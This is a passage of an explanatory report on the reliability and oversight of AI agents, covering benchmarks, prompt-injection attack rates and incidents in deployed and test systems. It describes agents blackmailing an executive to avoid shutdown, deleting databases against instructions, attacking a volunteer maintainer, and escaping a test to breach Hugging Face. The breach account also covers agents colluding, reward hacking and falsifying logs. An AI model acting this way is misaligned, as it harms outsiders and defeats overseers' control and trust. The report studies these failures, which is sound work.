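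A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it is bad at the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The tasks it sometimes solves are the best indicator of how unpredictable it is.

*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, shows why this helps. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, while an Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks in all eight attempts, and Gemini solved none that reliably. Someone who wants an agent that can do the widest range of tasks at least some of the time might choose Gemini, but anyone planning to leave the agent unattended should prefer Opus.

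Some failures are very predictable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, has a category of tasks on which 11 of 13 agents never got a single task right in all three attempts, so trying again did not fix the problem. In coding, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs rather than at least one.

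All of these figures depend on resetting the outside systems between attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the standard formulas assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind for later ones. An agent in real use gets no reset. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice on Monday, it starts Tuesday with a wrong ledger, which may cause further errors.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

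Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, also belong to a Princeton group that has tested whether agents are becoming more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them in twelve ways.

| Dimension | What the testers wanted to know | How they tested it |
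|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model judged each run |

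"Predictability" is narrower here than in the wider debate about agents, where it also covers much of what the group calls consistency and robustness.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web research and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

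Over those 24 months, accuracy rose clearly while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Consistency was the main weakness, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem.

The testers turned off the setting that makes a model choose words partly at random, where possible. Results still varied, because changes in server load and the order of calculations can alter a model's output. A deployer can't make an agent fully repeatable just by turning that setting off.

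The agents handled tool failures well but sometimes did worse when a request was reworded. This is a problem in an office, where two clerks will rarely phrase the same instruction identically. The agents' confidence ratings have become more accurate on average, but an agent can have the right average and still give the same rating to its good and bad work. On GAIA, newer agents were not noticeably better at telling the two apart, and some of the newest models were worse. This weakens the case for relying on agents to ask for help when they are unsure.

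The overall finding is convincing in direction, but the gap between the two trends is not a precise quantity.

The two scales have different units, so a ten-point rise in accuracy doesn't correspond to any particular rise in reliability. The reliability score also counts whether the agent took similar steps at similar cost from one run to the next. An invoice agent that finds the same credit note through different steps scores lower, though the company using it may not care.

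An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. In Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while another succeeds on 50.3% and scores only 0.55. The less accurate agent scores higher because it fails so regularly. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns about this problem.

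The group has had to correct two errors in its work. Its original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, so four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. The group also found that agents could access some of the GAIA answers, in stored files or online, and blocked that access. The general trend remained after both corrections.

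Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will improve on its own as agents become more capable. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Their results for GPT-5.5 support this. Princeton's *Agent* page gives the model 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on one of the two tests, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The study still covers only two tests, with one software set-up for each, and its newest models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

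### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon and calculates an 80% horizon in the same way.

The tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time may be much shorter than those it can complete half the time. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it put the 50% horizon at tasks that would take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and the 80% horizon at tasks that would take 27 minutes.

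METR reads both figures from one curve fitted to the results. On that curve, the 90% horizon would be under seven minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. The 99% figure is too far outside what the tasks can measure to be taken literally, but it shows how quickly the length of task an agent can manage shrinks as the required success rate rises.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised set of tasks and raised its estimate of the model's 50% horizon to 320 minutes. In March it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. The newest models' horizons are therefore of little use for judging how large the gap is now.

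The horizon gap also measures unpredictability less directly than pass^k. An agent with an 80% horizon might fail one run in five on every task of that length, or it might always fail the same fifth of the tasks and always complete the rest.

### Staying within scope

An agent can complete a task and still do something it had no authority to do. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their test would pass an agent that returned a customer's goods without first getting the required confirmation, as long as the database ended up correct. To find out how often agents exceed their authority, testers have to examine the agents' actions during the task.

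The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a controlled test in July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, all in 10 of the runs. That is about 8% of runs, but with so few cases, the underlying rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%. The affected runs averaged nearly two unsanctioned actions each, which suggests that an agent that has overstepped once deserves closer attention for the rest of the task.

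In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, meaning software that other systems depend on, in 29.2% of runs in a fully simulated environment. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web gives both figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

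AISI ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or actions, switched off. The result is therefore evidence about the model itself, and the rate could be much lower for customers using it with those safeguards. The comparison with Sol also mixes willingness with skill, because an attack counts only if the model is able to complete it. For oversight, the combination matters more than either part, because a model that exceeds its authority and is good at it needs tighter limits on access than one that usually fails.

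### Prompt injection

Unlike the tests described above, prompt injection tests involve an attacker. Syed and colleagues describe an early benchmark by Zhan and others that tried 1,054 cases on 30 agents. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the injected instructions about a quarter of the time, and more often when the testers reinforced them.

A much larger public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026), produced lower attack success rates. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so someone who read only that reply would have missed it.

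A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

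Rates per attempt seem to be falling, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because the tests used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. A model may also do well against older attacks because its developer trained it on them. None of these results comes close to the assurance a company would want before letting an agent read strangers' email and make unlimited payments.

### The agentic misalignment experiment

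Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether agents would deliberately act against their employers. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon.

Many of the models tried to blackmail him, though no one had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

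Critics rightly called the scenario contrived. The experimenters had removed the easier and more ethical options, so the agent had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. They had also placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, as a novelist might. A model trained on a lot of fiction could have treated the emails as a story and continued it.

Lynch and colleagues admitted these limitations and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They argued that it was still worth testing what agents would do under pressure before companies gave them more access and less supervision. They also checked whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it treated the scenario as a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of runs where its output described it as an evaluation.

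That is a good answer to the claim that the models were only playing along with an obvious test, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's statement about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. It also doesn't answer the criticism that such situations are rare. The experiment shows that models from several developers could take harmful actions without being asked, but the 96% rate comes from one carefully built scenario and isn't an estimate for offices in general.

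### From test rates to ordinary use

The same limit applies to every rate in these tests. Each rate measures how often an agent does something under stated conditions. Estimating how often it will happen in ordinary use also requires knowing how often those conditions arise. If an agent misbehaves in 96% of cases of a kind that comes up once in a million tasks, it would misbehave about once per million tasks. A 1% error rate on routine invoices would produce 10,000 errors per million invoices.

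Tests can also make agents look better than they are by using customers and records that are easier to deal with than real ones. In the test by Li and colleagues, the simulated customer is cooperative and never changes their mind. Huang and colleagues deliberately limited errors and ambiguities in the financial records. Tests can instead make agents look worse than they are if they remove safeguards that a deployed agent would have or leave out a colleague it could ask.

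Averages also hide how severe failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A test with a few hundred runs may include none of the catastrophic ones. The 2026 breaches during evaluations show that the test environment itself may not contain an agent as its designers intended.

There is reasonable evidence that newer models make fewer harmful mistakes in routine work. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations in recent models, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault, and in one category the agent made a change that went through but left the records wrong. Combining each model's failure rate with this category's share of its failures gives about 22% of all runs for o3-pro, an OpenAI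 model from 2025, but under 1% for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The true figures are probably higher, since runs in the other categories could also have changed records.

Astra therefore looks much safer than o3-pro when updating a customer's booking, but much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated attack test. These results can both be right, which fits the UN panel's warning that greater competence doesn't make an agent safer in every respect.

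## Reported incidents in working systems

In a working system, an agent's mistakes can reach customers and strangers. Public evidence about these mistakes comes mostly from the companies involved, the people affected, and journalists with inside sources. A useful test for each case is whether a fixed script with the same access would have done the same harm. If so, the company needed tighter permissions, and the incident is weak evidence that the agent's unpredictability justifies stricter rules.

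### Deletions at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent had permission to change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without asking him, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He discovered the loss himself and made it public within days. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

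These details come from the two men's public statements, but they are enough to show the weak point, which was that Lemkin's instruction to get approval existed only in the text the model read. Nothing in the database enforced it. A script with the same access could have done the same damage, but only if someone had written the deletion into it.

The facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report published two months later, people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption to service lasted 13 hours.

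Amazon replied that the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. The Stack quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

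Some later accounts have made the outage sound larger than either Amazon or the newspaper's sources described. For example, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls it a "regional outage", which suggests that many services failed across a region.

Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer making a small repair by hand would probably not have started by deleting everything, but people do make comparable mistakes. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, wiped a live database by running a command on the wrong server. The Kiro deletion alone is therefore poor evidence that agents are more erratic than engineers.

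In a repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon employees say that AI tools received the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the employees are right, the agent worked under looser oversight than an engineer normally would, and applying the ordinary approval rule might have been enough to prevent the incident.

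### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published an 1,100-word post attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

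The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents on their own machines. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he had told it to find open-source projects, write and submit code, and check for replies on a schedule. He gave it an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, and he switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. He called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared.

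Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, noticed it himself and did most of the investigating. He worked out from the agent's public activity that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. That is good evidence that the agent was running unattended, but the operator could have told it beforehand to hit back at critics. The agent could also edit the file that set its personality, so its instructions that day may have differed from the ones the operator wrote. Longterm Wiki records that the operator kept the agent running for six days after the post and didn't explain why.

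The harm to a person's reputation is hard to measure. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw were in favor of the agent, mostly from people who had read its post but not his reply. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him.

A fixed script could have posted a stock insult, but it could not have researched a stranger and written an argument about him. The agent's permissions weren't unusual, since anyone can open a blog. If the operator is telling the truth, this is the clearest case of unforeseen behaviour causing harm in ordinary use. The isolated machine protected the operator's data, as he intended, but not the person the post was about. An approval gate for outgoing communications, which Singapore's IMDA recommends, would have applied to the post, but a private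 hobbyist has little reason to install one.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters quite a lot for rules. If so, the incident was harassment by a person with a new tool, and the main problem would be finding out who that person was. Shambaugh argues that the question matters less than people think, because the agent carried out the attack either way, and that may be true for his own safety.

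### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July 2026. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure its models' full abilities. It had also meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, with access to little more than an internal store of software packages.

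Agents got past those limits on 8 July. They exchanged messages, obtained login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and entered the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and accessed four private code repositories and limited internal data. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account at a firm that OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

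OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents edited one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change there, but the change never reached production.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later OpenAI, which was investigating its own systems, asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

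OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
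| 5 July | An outage led staff to evidence that agents had administrator access to the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

Security commentators have focused on these missed chances, as in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The alert of 27 June is the most instructive. The monitoring worked, and staff correctly identified the source two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. They could have stopped the run but judged that they didn't need to.

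### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning a good score by a route the designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that look impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

The test encouraged the second of these. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded after completing its task by probing systems it was supposed to leave alone, and such rewards make a model more likely to do the same again.

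The OpenAI technical report calls the breach an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. That is a fair description of its scale, but less so of the behaviour involved. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break through its restrictions and failed, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. Missing files are common in offices, so this small event may be better evidence of how ordinary agents behave than the later breach.

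METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied the main independent account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An internal research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

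The investigators partly disagree with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out their flags but expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Those agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

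If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have solved the problem. An agent may have a similar reason to mislead whenever it expects someone to check how it did a job, as the invoice agent's auditors do.

OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so unclear instructions don't explain the attack either. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined in. Messages from other agents seem to have worked much like a prompt injection, except that no attacker wrote them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who helped write the company's technical account, nevertheless said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

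The investigation was independent only within limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The team had far too much material to read in six days, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out deception by those agents.

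The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always in small experiments. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts, or if OpenAI missed the experiments. Which explanation is correct remains unsettled, and it matters to any company that plans to rely on logs to oversee agents.

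### Other tests that went wrong

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests in which someone had left the agent connected to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times describes each one:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
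- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and real systems installed it.

One of the incidents went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). An important difference from OpenAI's agents is that testers had asked these agents to attack something and had told them that they were inside a simulation. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, but it had been misinformed about where it was operating. The case of Opus 4.6 is odder because it tried to stop and couldn't, which indicates a fault in the test, perhaps a dangerous one.

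Other developers have reported similar failures. According to TechTarget, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. The Kimi K3 incident did little harm beyond spoiling the test. Researchers working on Alibaba's agent model ROME had noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency as early as December 2025.

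On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a near miss involving an agent whose context, the text a model has available to work from, had been reset. The agent then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training meant to help models resist prompt injection caused the behaviour. If so, a safeguard produced a new hazard, the kind of interaction Perrow warned about.

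### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Main cause | Would a fixed script with the same access have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Excess permissions and unforeseen behaviour | Only if someone had written the deletion into it |
| Amazon's Kiro | Excess permissions, possibly with unforeseen behaviour | Only if someone had written the deletion into it |
| OpenClaw agent | Unforeseen behaviour, on the operator's account | No |
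| Hugging Face | Faulty test set-up and unforeseen behaviour | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Faulty test set-up | Possibly, if the script looked up its target by name |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Faulty test set-up | Yes, if the script's job was to upload the package |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Faulty test set-up and unforeseen behaviour | No |
| OpenAI, email scripts | Unforeseen behaviour | No, and the agent did no harm |

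Sorting these incidents involves some judgement. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not granted the agents access to the internet or to another company's servers, though one could call it a case of excess permissions because the package store gave them more access than they needed. A skilled attacker could have written a program to take the same route, but nobody at OpenAI would have written one for a routine test.

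Access limits would have prevented the deletions at Replit and Amazon, and a closed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's breaches. Both measures are inexpensive and familiar. The Hugging Face breach would have been harder to prevent, because OpenAI had imposed such limits and the agents found flaws in them that the software's maker did not know about. Access limits remain the best first defence, but a company that gives agents hard tasks and a lot of time can't assume they will hold.

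### Loss of control or poor security?

Stuart Russell sees these events as early losses of control. According to Hindustan Times, he said at a conference in November that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and then returned to take over a large part of OpenAI. He added that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

The incident clearly fits two parts of the UN panel's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents and the agents ignored its directions. It is less clear that OpenAI couldn't stop them, because nobody tried for eleven days after the agents reached the internet. Staff then ended the test runs within about a day of trying, though they found one more copy of a related model still running on 29 July.

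Russell's remark about a large part of OpenAI also goes further than the company's account, which describes administrator access to a single research cluster. OpenAI has an interest in describing the damage narrowly, and the outside investigators did not examine that part of the incident.

Many security specialists find the events familiar. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout, argues against treating the breach solely as a failure of AI. Companies have dealt with forgotten network connections and excessive user permissions for decades. In some of the 2026 incidents, the network enforced a different boundary from the one set in the instructions.

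On this view, the word "rogue" is misleading because it draws attention to the agent and away from the people who connected it or let it continue. That complaint is reasonable in the case of Hugging Face, given the decision of 27 June. But the term "user error" can also deflect blame. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming an engineer's permissions and saying little about the product's choice to delete an environment.

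Treating the incident as a security failure explains how the agents got out much better than why they tried. Firms usually plan for hostile outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee, but they do not expect hundreds of their own test programs to look for weaknesses together and share what they find. Better security might have contained the agents, but it would not have changed the behaviour that OpenAI had already seen in a spreadsheet task.

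In practice, the two sides ask for many of the same things. The Forescout manager wants networks that refuse connections by default, authorisation at the moment of any high-impact action, independent tests of containment, and rehearsed rollbacks. Few offices apply all of these measures to ordinary software, so the "ordinary security" reading still leads to stricter oversight. The two sides disagree mainly about restricting the models. The manager warns that attackers can switch to another model when they meet a restriction, while smaller defenders may have no alternative. Russell has pointed to proposals that would keep a system off the market if it failed tests of safety and control.

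### Limits of the case reports

Reported incidents are rising, but the counts are hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents by then, and the news from Hugging Face probably made them more likely to report incidents. No one knows how many runs passed without incident, so the number of incidents per run can't be calculated.

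The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of the total. But they made up over 90% of the agents on the message board at the height of the attack. A monitor that sampled agents at random might have detected very little wrong until the board became busy.

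Disclosure is also selective. The public learned about the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper, and about the Hugging Face incident because the victim published first. A company may eventually have to admit that its agent breached an outsider's systems, but it can usually keep quiet if the agent damaged only the company's own records. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent dramatic breaches relative to mundane losses, such as paying a supplier twice.

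Most of the 2026 cases also come from tests with safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for, but they still give some reason to think customers face a much lower risk than the July tests suggest.

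That protection depends on the deployer keeping it in place. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The operator of MJ Rathbun chose a setup in which no provider could see everything his agent was doing.

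## Data on agents in use and on the people who supervise them

Incident reports leave out runs in which nothing went wrong. Usage records include those runs, but the companies that sell agents hold most of the records. One of the most detailed public accounts is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026.

### Anthropic's usage records

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its Claude models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link one call to the next, so it judged each call separately. It also studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, whose sessions it could follow from start to finish.

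Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data because of privacy limits, so they had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. Autonomy is low when the agent seems to be following explicit instructions and high when it seems to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

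| Kind of task | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The table shows some of the highest averages, but the vast majority of calls were low-risk. Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. It classified 73% of calls as involving a person in some way, and only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

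Some of these ratings are doubtful. Trading cryptocurrency scored barely higher for risk than sending meeting reminders, perhaps because Claude treated the trades as simulations. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. It also checked a set of ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported one when there was none. The 73% is therefore probably too high as a measure of the human involvement visible in the calls, but some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

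The 0.8% is also a share of actions, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much larger. If a task takes 50 calls and the irreversible ones fall at random, about a third of tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33%), though they probably cluster in a few kinds of work. Counting calls also gives the most weight to the busiest agents, so a coding agent that makes 300 file edits counts 300 times as much as an invoice agent that makes one payment.

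A developer that measures its own product with its own model has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't check the data. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed most of these limitations.

### From approving to watching

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

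Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable reading, but part of the change is automatic, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often people stepped in before damage happened.

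Supervising an agent as it runs works better for coding than for most other tasks, because programmers can test code and discard it before anyone uses it. Anthropic accepts that agents in other fields may be harder to supervise this way. A payment, for example, may go through in a second, which leaves little time to stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

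People are less involved in complex work, where errors can build up over more steps. They were involved in some way in 87% of API calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. It stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments, which fits the Princeton group's finding that some newer agents are no better at telling their good work from their bad.

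### British financial firms

Outside software, some of the best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 (about 84 firms) had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy.

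Another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers, but fewer than 10% used or planned to use them to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

The survey describes only the firms that took part, and they were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful. Counts of firms also don't show how much each one uses AI. The ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important. Checks on data risks were more common before deployment than monitoring was afterwards, so some firms may know more about what they authorised an agent to do than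 about what it now does.

Other surveys give quite different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. The gap between 93% and 2% probably comes mostly from the wording, since an agent that sorts a mailbox unattended has some autonomy, but few people would call that autonomy broad.

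### What developers publish about safety

A company often can't find out how risky an agent is before buying it. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined information about 30 prominent agents that was public by the end of 2025. It has eight safety entries for each agent, and it found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

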